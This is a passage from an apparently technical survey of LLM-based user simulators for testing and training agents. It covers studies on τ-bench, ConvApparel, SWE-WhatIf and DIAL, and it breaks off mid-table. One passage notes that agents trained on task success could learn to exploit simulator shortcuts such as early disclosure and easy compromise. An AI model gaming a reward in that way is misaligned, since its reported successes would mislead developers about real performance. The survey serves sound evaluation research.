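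The changing state also has a drawback, because the tester can no longer simply specify a frustrated user. Tennenholtz and colleagues regain some control by setting a starting mood and a rule for how it changes, for instance that patience runs out quickly when the agent misunderstands or rambles. With this low-patience profile, frustration emerged in 38.6% of conversations with a dry, long-winded assistant and in 9.8% with an empathetic one, so it now depends on the agent's behavior, as it should. But nobody recruited a matching group of impatient people, so it isn't known whether 38.6% is realistic.

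The third remedy keeps the label and adds the system prompt of the agent in each logged conversation to the simulator's prompt during fine-tuning, so the simulator can learn that the same label goes with different behaviour for different agents. This requires logs from several agents and relies on the simulator generalising to new ones. If an agent's system prompt is secret, the paper suggests using a short written summary of the agent's observed behaviour instead.

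### The footwear test

To test the remedies on unfamiliar agents, Tennenholtz and colleagues used an extended version of ConvApparel, a dataset of conversations in which paid participants shop for clothes with an assistant. The extended version includes 13 footwear assistants, most of them with a strong personality. The researchers trained the simulators on conversations with nine of these assistants and tested them with the other four: a domain expert, an empathetic listener, an enthusiastic rambler and an "efficient matchmaker", which answers in at most 40 words and skips all pleasantries.

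The matchmaker caused the most trouble. The last row of the table covers all four assistants and shows the variance in the number of words a simulated user writes per conversation, divided by the same variance for human users, so the ideal value is 1.

| | People | Label only | Label and agent's prompt | Changing state | Changing state and agent's prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words per turn | 11.7 | 25.4 | 13.2 | 14.1 | 11.8 |
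| Negative sentiment | 11.9% | 26.8% | 16.4% | 18.2% | 12.2% |
| Step-by-step refinement | 41.3% | 8.8% | 32.6% | 24.8% | 40.9% |
| Variance ratio, five-turn conversations | 1.00 | 4.89 | 1.81 | 1.35 | 1.02 |

With the terse assistant, the standard label-conditioned simulator wrote more than twice as much as people did and was negative more than twice as often. With the domain expert, it wrote too little, at 8.8 words per turn compared with 12.0 for people. A fixed correction wouldn't solve this because the direction of the error depends on the agent. Each remedy helped on its own, and combining them brought the simulator close to the human figures.

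People talked to the original assistants, whereas the simulators talked to fine-tuned models that imitated those assistants. Some of the difference between the simulators' figures and the human figures may come from the imitations. Comparisons between the four simulators are more reliable because all four talked to the same models.

The evidence that the variance grows with every turn is mixed. For the standard simulator, the ratio rose from 1.76 in two-turn conversations to 4.89 in five-turn ones, but the confidence intervals are wide (0.34 to 3.00 and 1.25 to 8.30). A more direct test estimated the ratios ρ_t with two classifiers, one trained on logs from the old agents and the other on logs from the new ones. The variance of W rose from 0.24 after two turns to 5.14 after five, and from 0.19 to 3.81 when the researchers repeated the test with simulators from another model family, Qwen3.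 For the simulator with both remedies, the variance was still only 0.05 after five turns. That figure isn't quite comparable, because for simulators with a changing state the researchers calculated the ratio relative to the turn-by-turn states instead of the label.

### From testing agents to training them

All of this concerns simulators that condition on labels and are used to evaluate finished agents. Tennenholtz and colleagues did not train any agent against them. Theorem 1 does not apply to τ-bench's simulated customers, because the designers write each customer's instruction before the conversation starts. The drift that Lin and colleagues describe could still affect these customers.

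A natural inference is that label-conditioned simulators would also do harm in training. In the recommender example, suppose the reward is 1 for a purchase. With people, recommending the good item instead of the poor one raises the expected reward by 0.6, but with the simulator it makes no difference. If every rollout in a GRPO group has the same label, the rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing. If the labels differ between rollouts, the advantages depend on the labels and not on what the agent recommended. Real simulators follow their labels imperfectly, so some training signal would probably remain.

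Here too, a frozen simulator would become less accurate as the agent changes. The problem would be worst for an agent that learns to prevent frustration, because its simulated users would still get frustrated at the old rate.

These remedies may not work equally well during reinforcement learning. A changing state requires no information about the agent, so it could be used throughout training. Conditioning on the system prompt looks less promising, because reinforcement learning changes the agent's weights but usually not its prompt. The simulator would keep receiving the same description of the agent unless someone repeatedly updated it to reflect the agent's recent behaviour.

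## Comparisons with real users: how simulators respond when the agent errs

The flight example used invented reactions to a wrong booking. To measure how people and simulators actually react, researchers have to put both in the same situation. τ-bench comes close to allowing this, because a person can play the customer while the agent, the task and the scoring stay the same.

### 451 people as τ-bench customers

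Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants. Participants read a τ-bench instruction, played the customer it describes in a conversation with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and then rated the agent. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, making 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 LLMs play the same customers with the same agent. Four of these were fine-tuned to simulate users or sound human, and the rest were general-purpose models.

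The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time, and less often with all four specialised models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the specialised models' trouble with complex role-playing instructions, not to greater realism. For example, one of these models sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

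However, the participants' chat window also displayed the agent's tool calls and some of its intermediate reasoning, which τ-bench's simulated customer never sees. A participant could therefore notice a wrong date in a tool call even if the agent's message didn't mention the date.

Zhou and colleagues also kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that participants had followed the instructions with reasonable effort. In a test on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers had accepted. Some filter is necessary when people are paid to act, but this one may have removed careless or impatient participants, who resemble some real customers.

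### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine six comparisons into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 covers communication style, D2 how much information users give and when, D3 how they ask for and respond to clarification, and D4 how they react to errors. Each of these averages several features, such as the share of user turns that contain a polite word. If the simulator's average for a feature is M and the human average is H, the score for that feature is

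Dice = 100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

The score is 100 if the two averages are equal. GPT-4o used a politeness marker in 49.0% of its turns as a customer, and people used one in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Because the formula compares averages, a simulator that sounds slightly annoyed in every conversation could match a population in which most people stay calm and a few are furious.

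ECE (expected calibration error) compares the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the absolute difference between the two rates at each level, and average the differences, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. Eval measures how closely an LLM's ratings of the agent match the participants' ratings.

Comparing the three groups of people with one another gives a USI of 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and the worst scored 46.9. More capable models weren't reliably more faithful. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 66.0, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. OpenAI's models were the exception, rising from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1.

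Phan and colleagues later computed the index for newer models without the ratings. GPT-5.5 scored 76.7 and Claude Opus 5 scored 69.3. DeepSeek-V3.1 would have scored 76.4 by the same formula, slightly below GPT-5.5 and above Claude Opus 5, although the two studies used different agents.

A high score on reactions doesn't guarantee realistic outcomes. GPT-5.1 had the best D4 score of all 31 simulators (88.1) but one of the higher calibration errors (0.172). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a D4 score of only 48.9, but its calibration error of 0.081 was as low as the error between groups of people.

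### Frustration, accusations and changes of plan

D4 is the part of the index most relevant to what happens after a mistake. It counts expressions of emotion or frustration in the user's turns, accusatory words such as "useless", and signs of a change of plan, such as "instead" or "let's try". Simulators scored between 43 and 88, compared with 93.5 for people. Zhou and colleagues report that people were more accusatory, while simulators more often redirected the conversation politely. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people.

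These counts include all user turns, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. "I'd like the red one instead" is an ordinary way to request an exchange, but it contains a word that signals a change of plan. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that D4 measures how common such language is in a conversation, not how users respond to a particular failure. Whether simulators change their approach more or less often than people also depends on the model. In a smaller experiment on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini changed its approach in 8% of turns and people in 12%.

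That experiment also tested whether a better prompt would help. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. Its messages became less polite, as intended, but its share of emotional turns, which had matched people's at 1.3%, fell to 0.7%. Its D4 score dropped from 73.6 to 50.1, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. This was only one prompt for one model, so another prompt might still work.

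One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to compare reactions in free conversation. A customer wants to change a trip from New York to Chicago. When the human participant gave a reservation number and the agent found a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the participant replied that it was the wrong reservation, and later just repeated "Wrong reservation". When GPT-4o played the same customer, the agent pointed out that a reservation was for Seattle and Dallas. The simulated customer apologised, asked for help finding the right trip and told the agent to add three bags to the Seattle booking.

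The simulated customer is more accommodating than the human participant. Zhou and colleagues present this as a reaction to an agent that retrieved the wrong reservation, but in their excerpt the participant had supplied the reservation number. The two customers were also replying to different messages, because the conversations had already diverged.

### People let mistakes pass too

Real customers don't object to every mistake. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of their conversations that τ-bench scored as failures. Some of these may not have been the agent's errors, because τ-bench accepts only one final state of the database and can reject a solution that would satisfy a reasonable customer. Later audits also found faulty tasks and rewards in the version used here. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with the 40% of people who silently accepted wrong bookings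 in the invented example. Still, if even half of the 70.6% involved real errors by the agent, participants would have overlooked the error in about a third of all failures.

A simulator that objects to every wrong booking would then be unrealistic, even if each objection sounded sensible. The participants also had nothing to lose if the booking was wrong. Someone who actually had to fly on 14 June would probably check the date more carefully and be angrier about a mistake, so a role-playing study may overestimate silent acceptance and underestimate frustration.

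LLMs rated the agent more generously than the participants did. For the same conversations, GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 18% of the rating scale for overall performance and 55% for how human the agent seemed, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task had been completed. If such ratings served as the reward in GRPO, inflating them all by the same amount would have no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. Inflating the ratings of poor conversations more than those of good ones would distort training.

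### Success rates that are too high and too low

Phan and colleagues report a larger gap in success rates. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, 63.6% of conversations with real users succeeded, compared with 82.4 to 84.4% when three frontier models played the customer and only about 48% when two small pretrained models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, did. With the purpose-built simulators they tested, including their own MIMESIS models, the success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with real users. These results suggest that simulators can make a task much easier or much harder than real users do.

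However, Phan and colleagues probably reused the human data from Zhou and colleagues, in which people talked to GPT-5.2, because the human figure and the human reference values for the index are the same in both studies. GPT-5.5 might have done better with the same people, so part of the gap of 19 to 21 points could come from the newer agent. In Zhou and colleagues' own data, where people and simulators talked to the same agent, the largest gap is 14 points. The small Qwen models, by contrast, may make the task harder than people do by an even wider margin than in the published numbers.

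The same problem affects the apparent accuracy of MIMESIS-9B. Its calibration error was 0.069, lower than the 0.081 between groups of people. But if people would have succeeded more often with GPT-5.5 than they did with GPT-5.2, a simulator that reproduces the GPT-5.2 success rates with GPT-5.5 is somewhat too difficult.

A simulated customer can cause a failure by leaving in anger, forgetting half the request or inventing an order number, so a low success rate doesn't prove that the simulator over-reacts. An over-reactive simulator needs more patience, whereas a forgetful one needs to keep track of its goal.

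### Who causes the failures

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at failed conversations. They ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four of these tasks with the same GPT-4o agent. The researchers removed personality descriptions from the instructions and asked participants to behave naturally.

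By design, the agent's average success rate with the simulated customer on these tasks was 50%. With participants from the United States, it was 45.2%. These averages are close because the success rates with the simulator were too low on some tasks and too high on others, and the errors partly cancelled. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, its success rate with people was 39.0%.

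Chance may explain part of the surprising result on the hardest tasks. If the agent's true success rate with the simulator is 20%, it will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain by chance, but each level contained only three tasks.

Seshadri and colleagues then read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and decided who was responsible for each failure.

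| Source of the failure | Simulated customers | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

The agent was at fault twice as often with simulated customers as with real ones. The difference is about 24 points, but each column has only 45 conversations, so the margin of error is roughly 19 points either way. The direction of the difference is therefore more certain than its size. Seshadri and colleagues attribute the pattern to people being ambiguous, misunderstanding, and only partly following the instructions.

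An agent trained only with such simulators would get less practice with misunderstandings that start with the user. It might become good at correcting a date it got wrong but remain poor at noticing that the customer has mixed up two orders. However, some of the participants' mistakes probably come from the experiment. A participant can misread the task instruction and ask for the wrong product, whereas real customers usually know what they want, even if they explain it badly. The labels also record only the cause of a failure, not what the customer did afterwards.

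Some of the agent's mistakes were also more or less common with simulated customers than with people. The agent took unnecessary actions in 5.6% of simulated conversations, compared with 7.6 to 13.3% for the different groups of people. This difference matters for recovery because an unnecessary change to an order can be impossible to undo. The agent left out required information or got it wrong more often with simulated customers, in 31.4% of conversations compared with 12.2 to 23.6%. It called a correct tool with wrong details, as in the flight example, in 32.2% of simulated conversations, which is within the range for people (23.2 to 45.8%).

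### Different people, different gaps

Both studies compared simulators with more than one kind of human user. Seshadri and colleagues divided their American participants into two self-described groups, white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with the first group and 39.4% with the second. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%.

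The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The simulated customer also matched speakers of African American Vernacular English less closely, with a calibration error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the other group. Race and dialect coincided in this sample, so the researchers couldn't separate their effects. Differences between participants from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were not statistically significant.

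Making the simulator more realistic for one group can make it less realistic for another. Simulated customers used polite expressions in 39.2% of their turns, about twice as often as people, so Seshadri and colleagues prompted the simulator to use them sparingly. Its calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. After this change, 11 of the 18 tasks also changed difficulty level, which shows that difficulty ratings based on five runs can be unstable.

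The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 67.0% of conversations when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who compared results before and after such a switch could mistake the increase for an improvement in the agent.

### How simulated customers make a task easier

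*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines in detail what simulated customers do to help the agent, which higher success rates don't show. Its simulator, also called ARGUS, brings back the agenda of Schatzmann and colleagues, a stack of things the customer still has to say. Before each message, an LLM updates the stack, and a separate step then writes the message. The paper compares ARGUS with five other ways of prompting a simulator, mainly on a corrected version of τ²-bench and on MultiWOZ, an older collection of tasks such as booking hotels and trains.

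An LLM judge checked every conversation for 12 kinds of simulator error, including invented facts, violated constraints and premature endings. Zheng and colleagues call a success *illusory* if the agent completed the task but the simulator had broken at least one of these rules. The share of illusory successes is

illusory successes / all successes

For the five other methods it was between 48.1% and 60.6%. For ARGUS it was 33.6%.

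Many illusory successes involved early disclosure, in which the customer gives away important details, or even the next steps, before the agent asks. In the flight example, if the customer opens with the date, time of day and price limit, the agent no longer has to choose between asking and guessing. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared simulators with people. In their experiment on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43% of its words in its first two turns, while people used 32%. In one conversation about returning an air purifier, the human customer took eight turns and, when asked for a name and postcode, gave only those. GPT-4o used full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number and finished in three turns.

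Another shortcut is unconditional compromise, where the customer gives in as soon as the agent struggles. This can produce a success even in a benchmark that checks the final database, because many τ-bench instructions contain a fallback. For example, one customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, but only the thermostat if no suitable keyboard is available. When there is none, the agent should find this out by searching the stock and then tell the customer. If the customer drops the keyboard at the first sign of trouble, the agent reaches the correct final state without a proper search and gets the same reward. Compromise without a fallback would still fail, as accepting the flight on 15 June would leave the wrong booking in the database.

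The share of illusory successes doesn't measure how many of these tasks the agent would otherwise have failed. The judge's list includes errors that give the agent no obvious help, such as leaving out the marker that ends the conversation, and the agent might have succeeded without them. Stricter simulation also didn't always make tasks harder. With the largest Qwen3 model as the customer, switching from the standard simulator to ARGUS raised the agent's success rate on retail tasks from 50.4% to 64.4% and lowered it on airline tasks from 47.2% to 42.4%. Standard simulators also omit requests and end conversations too early, and fixing these errors can offset the loss of help the agent got from other errors.

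Zheng and colleagues compared simulators with their instructions, not with people. Five of the authors labelled a sample of conversations, and the judge agreed with them fairly well (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), though less well on violated constraints (0.60). This agreement shows only that the judge applies the rules much as the authors do. Real customers sometimes state everything at once, abandon a preference or forget part of a request. The participants studied by Seshadri and colleagues caused most of the failures in their sample, and a simulator that imitated them faithfully would lose points on several of the 12 checks.

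Zheng and colleagues warn that agents trained only on task success could learn to exploit such shortcuts. This is plausible, but their agent and those in the comparisons with people were all fixed, so the results can't show what an agent would learn. Phan and colleagues did train agents, but tested them with other simulators. Early disclosure might not push an agent towards a bad habit. If the customer always gives the date unprompted, an agent that would have asked for it gets the same reward as one that would have guessed it.

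## Tests that change the agent and watch the simulated user

A simple way to check a simulator is to give it the start of a recorded conversation and compare its next message with the real user's. This only tests how the simulator reacts to the agent in the recording, but training produces a new agent that none of the recorded users talked to.

Several research groups have therefore changed the agent and checked whether the simulated user behaves differently in response. The difficulty is finding out how real users would have reacted.

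### Shoppers with an unhelpful assistant

The most direct solution is to have people talk to both agents. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) had 897 paid participants shop for clothes in 4,146 conversations. They randomly assigned about a fifth of the shopping tasks to an assistant instructed to be subtly unhelpful. It misread keywords, returned to questions the shopper had already answered and added trivia. Asked for black heels for a wedding, for example, it offered a fun fact about brides who wear black shoes. Its product search also used incomplete information. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and ticked how they had felt at each turn.

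Average frustration was 0.06 with the helpful assistant and 0.16 with the unhelpful one, while satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23. Shoppers also accepted recommendations less often, but that drop could be due to chance. Frustration was still uncommon even with an assistant designed to be confusing, so a simulator that became frustrated at every misread keyword would overreact. However, Meshi and Goldman (2026) mention in a Google Research post about *ConvApparel* that the researchers had told participants they were trying an experimental prototype that might perform poorly, so ordinary customers might be less forgiving.

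The researchers then tested three simulators based on Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, the second also received the three most similar human conversations as examples before each turn, and the third was fine-tuned on the human conversations. For the main test, the examples and fine-tuning data came only from conversations with the helpful assistant.

With the unhelpful assistant, the simulators with human data became more frustrated, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. The prompted simulator stayed what Meshi and Goldman call "unnaturally polite and patient", even though it was told in its prompt that its mood would probably worsen if it made no progress and that it could leave if annoyed.

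The table shows the distance between each simulator and people in conversations with the unhelpful assistant. This distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so 0 means they are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. For comparison, the last column gives the distance between two groups of people who both used the helpful assistant.

| User's action | Prompted | With examples | Fine-tuned | Two groups of people |
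| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criticising an item | 0.141 | 0.050 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 | 0.095 |
| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 | 0.050 |

For criticism and acceptance, the simulator fine-tuned only on data from the helpful assistant was as close to people as people were to one another. In Meshi and colleagues' table, it is closer to people than the simulator with examples on 8 of 11 measures, although they write that the simulator with examples generalised better. More surprisingly, it is also closer on 8 of 11 measures than their ordinary fine-tuned simulator, which should have benefited from also training on data from the unhelpful assistant. Either chance has a large effect on these distances or the new assistant wasn't different enough to make the test hard.

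A simulator that criticises too much can also get the same distance as one that criticises too little. The simulators' frustration and satisfaction are even less certain, because an LLM judge inferred them from the text. When the same judge rated real shoppers, its ratings correlated only weakly (about 0.17) with what the shoppers had reported, and it exaggerated the difference between the two assistants. Human observers did no better. The evidence that the simulators acted differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that they became frustrated to the right degree.

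This design records real reactions to each new agent, but every agent requires new participants. The study tested only one kind of bad assistant, and Meshi and colleagues note that a repetitive or long-winded one might have a different effect. The assistant was also unhelpful throughout, so the results don't show how shoppers respond when an agent makes a single mistake and then repairs it.

### Replaying a session with and without the mistake

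*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) uses objections from old recordings, so it needs no new participants. It draws on 89 sessions in which real developers worked with a coding agent and objected to at least one of its actions. If a new agent avoids that action, the developer should have less to complain about.

The SWE-WhatIf simulator stores a list of *intents*, which are outcomes or pieces of information the developer wanted, instead of a script of the developer's messages. LLMs extract these intents from the recording. Each intent has criteria, for example that a bug fix must not simply skip the failing test. It may also have conditions, such as that the developer only asks for a new test once the feature exists.

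An intent is *blocked* until its conditions hold, then *open*, meaning the simulated developer may bring it up, and *raised* once they have. It can also be *dropped* because it no longer applies, or *abandoned* because the agent has stopped making progress. After each agent turn, an LLM compares the agent's work with the criteria and conditions. The simulator then updates the states, chooses what to bring up next and writes a message in the developer's style. It should therefore object to an early commit only if the new agent makes one.

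For the test, another LLM listed the actions that each developer had corrected, objected to or reversed. A coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 then replayed every session under two instructions, one to repeat those actions and one to avoid them. Each replay received the score

score = s · (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

where s is the share of the developer's goals that the agent met, n_real the number of messages the real developer sent after the opening request, and n_sim the number the simulated developer sent. If the real developer sent five further messages and the agent meets 80% of the goals, the score is 1.2 when the simulated developer needs three messages and 0.53 when they need eight.

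With SWE-WhatIf as the user, the agent that avoided the disputed actions won on 52 tasks, lost on 23 and tied on 14. Counting a tie as half a win gives a win rate of 66.3%.

Kim and colleagues compared this with three other simulators. The goal-prompted simulator receives the same intents and criteria but doesn't track their states. SWE-Interact plays a terse colleague who reveals requirements one at a time, and SWE-Together chooses when to send each of the developer's recorded messages. The similarity column rates, from 0 to 100, how closely single replies matched the real developer's in the original recording. The last four columns give the share of replays in which an LLM labelled at least one error of each kind.

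| Simulator | Similarity | Win rate | Asks too early | Asks for extra work | Lets the agent carry on | Leaves out a request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-prompted | 26.3 | 55.1% | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| SWE-Interact | 35.0 | 50.6% | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| SWE-Together | 51.3 | 55.6% | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 66.3% | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

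SWE-Together shows that a simulator can under-react because it sticks closely to what a real person wrote. Its replies matched the recordings almost as well as SWE-WhatIf's did, but it barely distinguished between the two agents. When the agent did something new, no message in the script fitted, so the simulated developer usually accepted the work or told the agent to continue. In 96.1% of replays, it did this at least once where the real developer had stepped in.

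With the other simulators, the same two instructions produced win rates close to 50%, so SWE-WhatIf's result is unlikely to be due only to the second agent being better. But Kim and colleagues tested each win rate against chance, not against the other simulators' win rates, so the size of SWE-WhatIf's lead is uncertain. In about half of its replays, SWE-WhatIf also asked for work that the real developer never requested.

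A high win rate doesn't show that the simulator's reactions have the right strength. A simulator that sent six angry messages about an early commit would lower the first agent's score even more, and could do better on this test than a realistic one. Nobody observed the developers with either agent, so the test can only check whether the agent they would probably have preferred scores higher with the simulator.

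Some errors also come from the method itself. The simulated developer ignores anything the recording gives no evidence about. If a new agent fills the code with comments and the real developer never mentioned comments, the simulator won't either. But it reads every tool call and result, which a real developer may only skim, so it could object to mistakes that a person would miss.

In another study, 16 users of coding agents supplied their own sessions and read simulated replays of them with three other agents. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Thirteen agreed that the simulator asked for things and reacted as they would, though three said it kept insisting on a point they would have dropped. This is closer to a check with real users, but the participants read about failed tests afterwards, which is less annoying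 than waiting for an agent to fix them.

### Flaws planted in the simulator

Developers who can't recruit people for every new agent have to rely on the realism scores that come with most simulators. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether such scores can detect a faulty simulator. They started from real sessions in which people made websites, games or documents with an agent. They replayed each session with a normal simulator and again with one they had deliberately damaged, keeping the agent and the opening request the same. A useful score should be lower for the damaged version.

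They planted ten flaws. Some were crude, such as giving the user a different goal or switching to another language. Three are particularly relevant to how a simulated user treats mistakes:

- *Favouring one agent*: the user excuses a chosen agent's errors and gives it warmer feedback.
- *Approving broken work*: the user accepts results despite errors or missing requirements.
- *Carried-over dissatisfaction*: the user's profile treats annoyance with the original agent as a permanent trait, so the user keeps criticising an agent that meets every requirement. This is a planted version of the label bias that Tennenholtz and colleagues analyse.

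The researchers counted a flaw as detected if at least one measure in a set dropped reliably. The SimulatorArena and SWE-Together sets each detected six of the ten flaws, and the VISTA set detected five. None of the three detected the favouritism. Simulators that approved broken work even received higher combined scores from these sets than normal simulators did.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built a new set of measures that detected all ten. They designed it after seeing where the other measures had failed, and a set with more measures has more chances to detect something, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Some of the drops were also small. Favouritism, for example, lowered the agreement between the simulator's ranking of agents and a reference ranking by only 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1.

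A harder test mixes damaged conversations with normal ones, which is more realistic because few simulators approve broken work every time. The table below gives the probability that a measure scores a group of normal conversations higher than a group with the stated share of damaged ones, so 0.5 is chance. For each flaw, it shows the best new measure and the best older one. For broken work, the new measures are those that compare whole populations of users.

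| Planted flaw | Measures | 25% damaged | 50% damaged | All damaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favouring one agent | New | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| | Older | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Approving broken work | New | 0.46 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| | Older | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Carried-over dissatisfaction | New | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| | Older | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A simulated user who is always dissatisfied is fairly easy to detect, even when only a quarter of the conversations contain one. The new population measures do not detect at all a user who approves broken work in half of the conversations. The two instructions may not have been equally strong, but the pattern suggests that realism scores detect this kind of over-reaction better than under-reaction. This is worrying for training because leniency removes the pressure on the agent to avoid mistakes.

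One of the older measures in the table, the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index from the τ-bench comparison with 451 people, performed close to chance on all three flaws. It reached at most 0.61, even when every conversation was damaged.

Scores can also improve for the wrong reason. The normal simulator wrote more messages than real users did, so cutting its conversations short brought the average length closer to the human figure and raised some scores. Cutting conversations short should instead count as a flaw, because the user has less chance to inspect the work and request corrections.

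Simulators make similar mistakes even when they aren't instructed to. In one example, a user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel, and the image tool failed for both agents. One agent drew the images with code, while the other supplied only text prompts to paste into another program. The simulated user called both results "perfect". In another example, the real user complained that a program wasn't updating, while the simulated user found the programming error and told the agent how to fix it. Simulated users based on the model GPT-5.6 Terra included code in their messages about 3.5 times as often as real users.

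The population measures become less reliable when the agent changes, because they compare simulated users with real people who were talking to the original agents. If a new agent makes half as many errors, a faithful simulated user should complain less, but this may lower its score for realism. Checks on individual conversations, such as whether the user keeps the same goal, are less affected because they don't depend on the new agent causing the same reactions.

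### Measuring over-reaction

One of the new measures specifically concerns the reaction to errors. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues call it *outcome sensitivity*. They look at user turns that are clearly positive or negative and calculate how much more often the negative ones follow an error:

Δ = P(negative | error) − P(negative | no error)

The score compares this difference for simulated and real users:

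score = 100 · (1 − |Δ_sim − Δ_real| / 2)

Suppose 60% of people's reactions are negative after an error and 20% otherwise, so Δ_real is 0.4. Three invented simulators show how the score behaves.

| Simulator | Negative after an error | Negative otherwise | Δ_sim | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores errors | 20% | 20% | 0 | 80 |
| Always complains about errors | 100% | 20% | 0.8 | 80 |
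| Irritable all the time | 90% | 50% | 0.4 | 100 |

The simulator that ignores errors and the one that complains about all of them get the same score because the formula discards the sign of the difference. Reporting Δ_sim − Δ_real with its sign would distinguish them. The third simulator gets a perfect score although it is too negative in every situation, so the two rates also need to be reported separately. A simulator that doesn't react to errors at all still scores 80 here, so a score of 85 or 90 is less reassuring than it looks.

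The measure detects errors from signs that something failed to run, such as an error message. A flight booked for the wrong date produces no such message. The measure may therefore capture reactions to crashes better than reactions to mistakes that only the user can recognise. It also did not solve the problem of broken work, since none of the new population measures beat chance when half or fewer of the conversations contained the flaw.

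Counting negative turns doesn't measure how long a bad mood lasts. The participants who said their simulated selves kept insisting on a point were describing a different kind of over-reaction, in which the first objection is reasonable but the user won't let the matter go. In training, this persistence can do more harm than a strong first reaction because it prevents the agent from earning a reward for successfully repairing a mistake.

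### Failure rates across chatbot versions

A developer may not need a simulator to get every reaction right if it correctly predicts which version of an agent will fail more often. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Ash's users brought their own problems instead of playing a role, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of studies with paid participants.

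The researchers first fine-tuned a simulator on up to 160,000 real sessions. They then trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell simulated sessions from real ones. In each simulated session, they took the two messages that most clearly revealed that the session was simulated, generated eight alternatives for each and trained the simulator to prefer the most convincing one. They repeated the cycle three times, with a new discriminator each time. By the end, human judges who saw a real and a simulated session side by side picked the real one 55% of the time, compared with 67% before this extra training.

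The researchers ran simulated users with 14 versions of the chatbot and used GPT-5 to measure the share of chatbot messages with a problem, such as an unempathetic reply. They compared these failure rates with those in real conversations with the same versions. The correlation was 0.82 for the simulator after two cycles and 0.78 after three. It was 0.53 for the simulator with fine-tuning only and between 0.48 and 0.63 for three role-playing simulators.

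With only 14 versions, these correlations are imprecise. The rough 95% intervals overlap widely, running from 0.51 to 0.94 for the best simulator and from about 0 to 0.83 for the one with fine-tuning only. A correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of failure, so a simulator that halved every failure rate would still have a correlation of 1. The role-playing simulators did make the chatbot look too good. Their users agreed with it too often, and GPT-4o almost never played a user who was aggressive towards it.

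Part of the correlation may have little to do with the simulated users. If one version of the chatbot tends to give unempathetic replies, GPT-5 will flag them whether the user is real or simulated. In a sample of 100 sessions, a human annotator also agreed with only 45% of the problems GPT-5 flagged, although GPT-5 missed relatively few of the problems the annotator found. The simulator's prompt also contained a summary of the session it was simulating, so the label bias described by Tennenholtz and colleagues could carry a user's reactions to the old chatbot over to a new one.

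Zhu and colleagues also trained three chatbots on simulated data to reduce the number of problems, then compared each with its earlier version, both in simulation and with real users. They used the simulator with fine-tuning only for this comparison.

| Chatbot | Simulated users: before → after | Real users: before → after |
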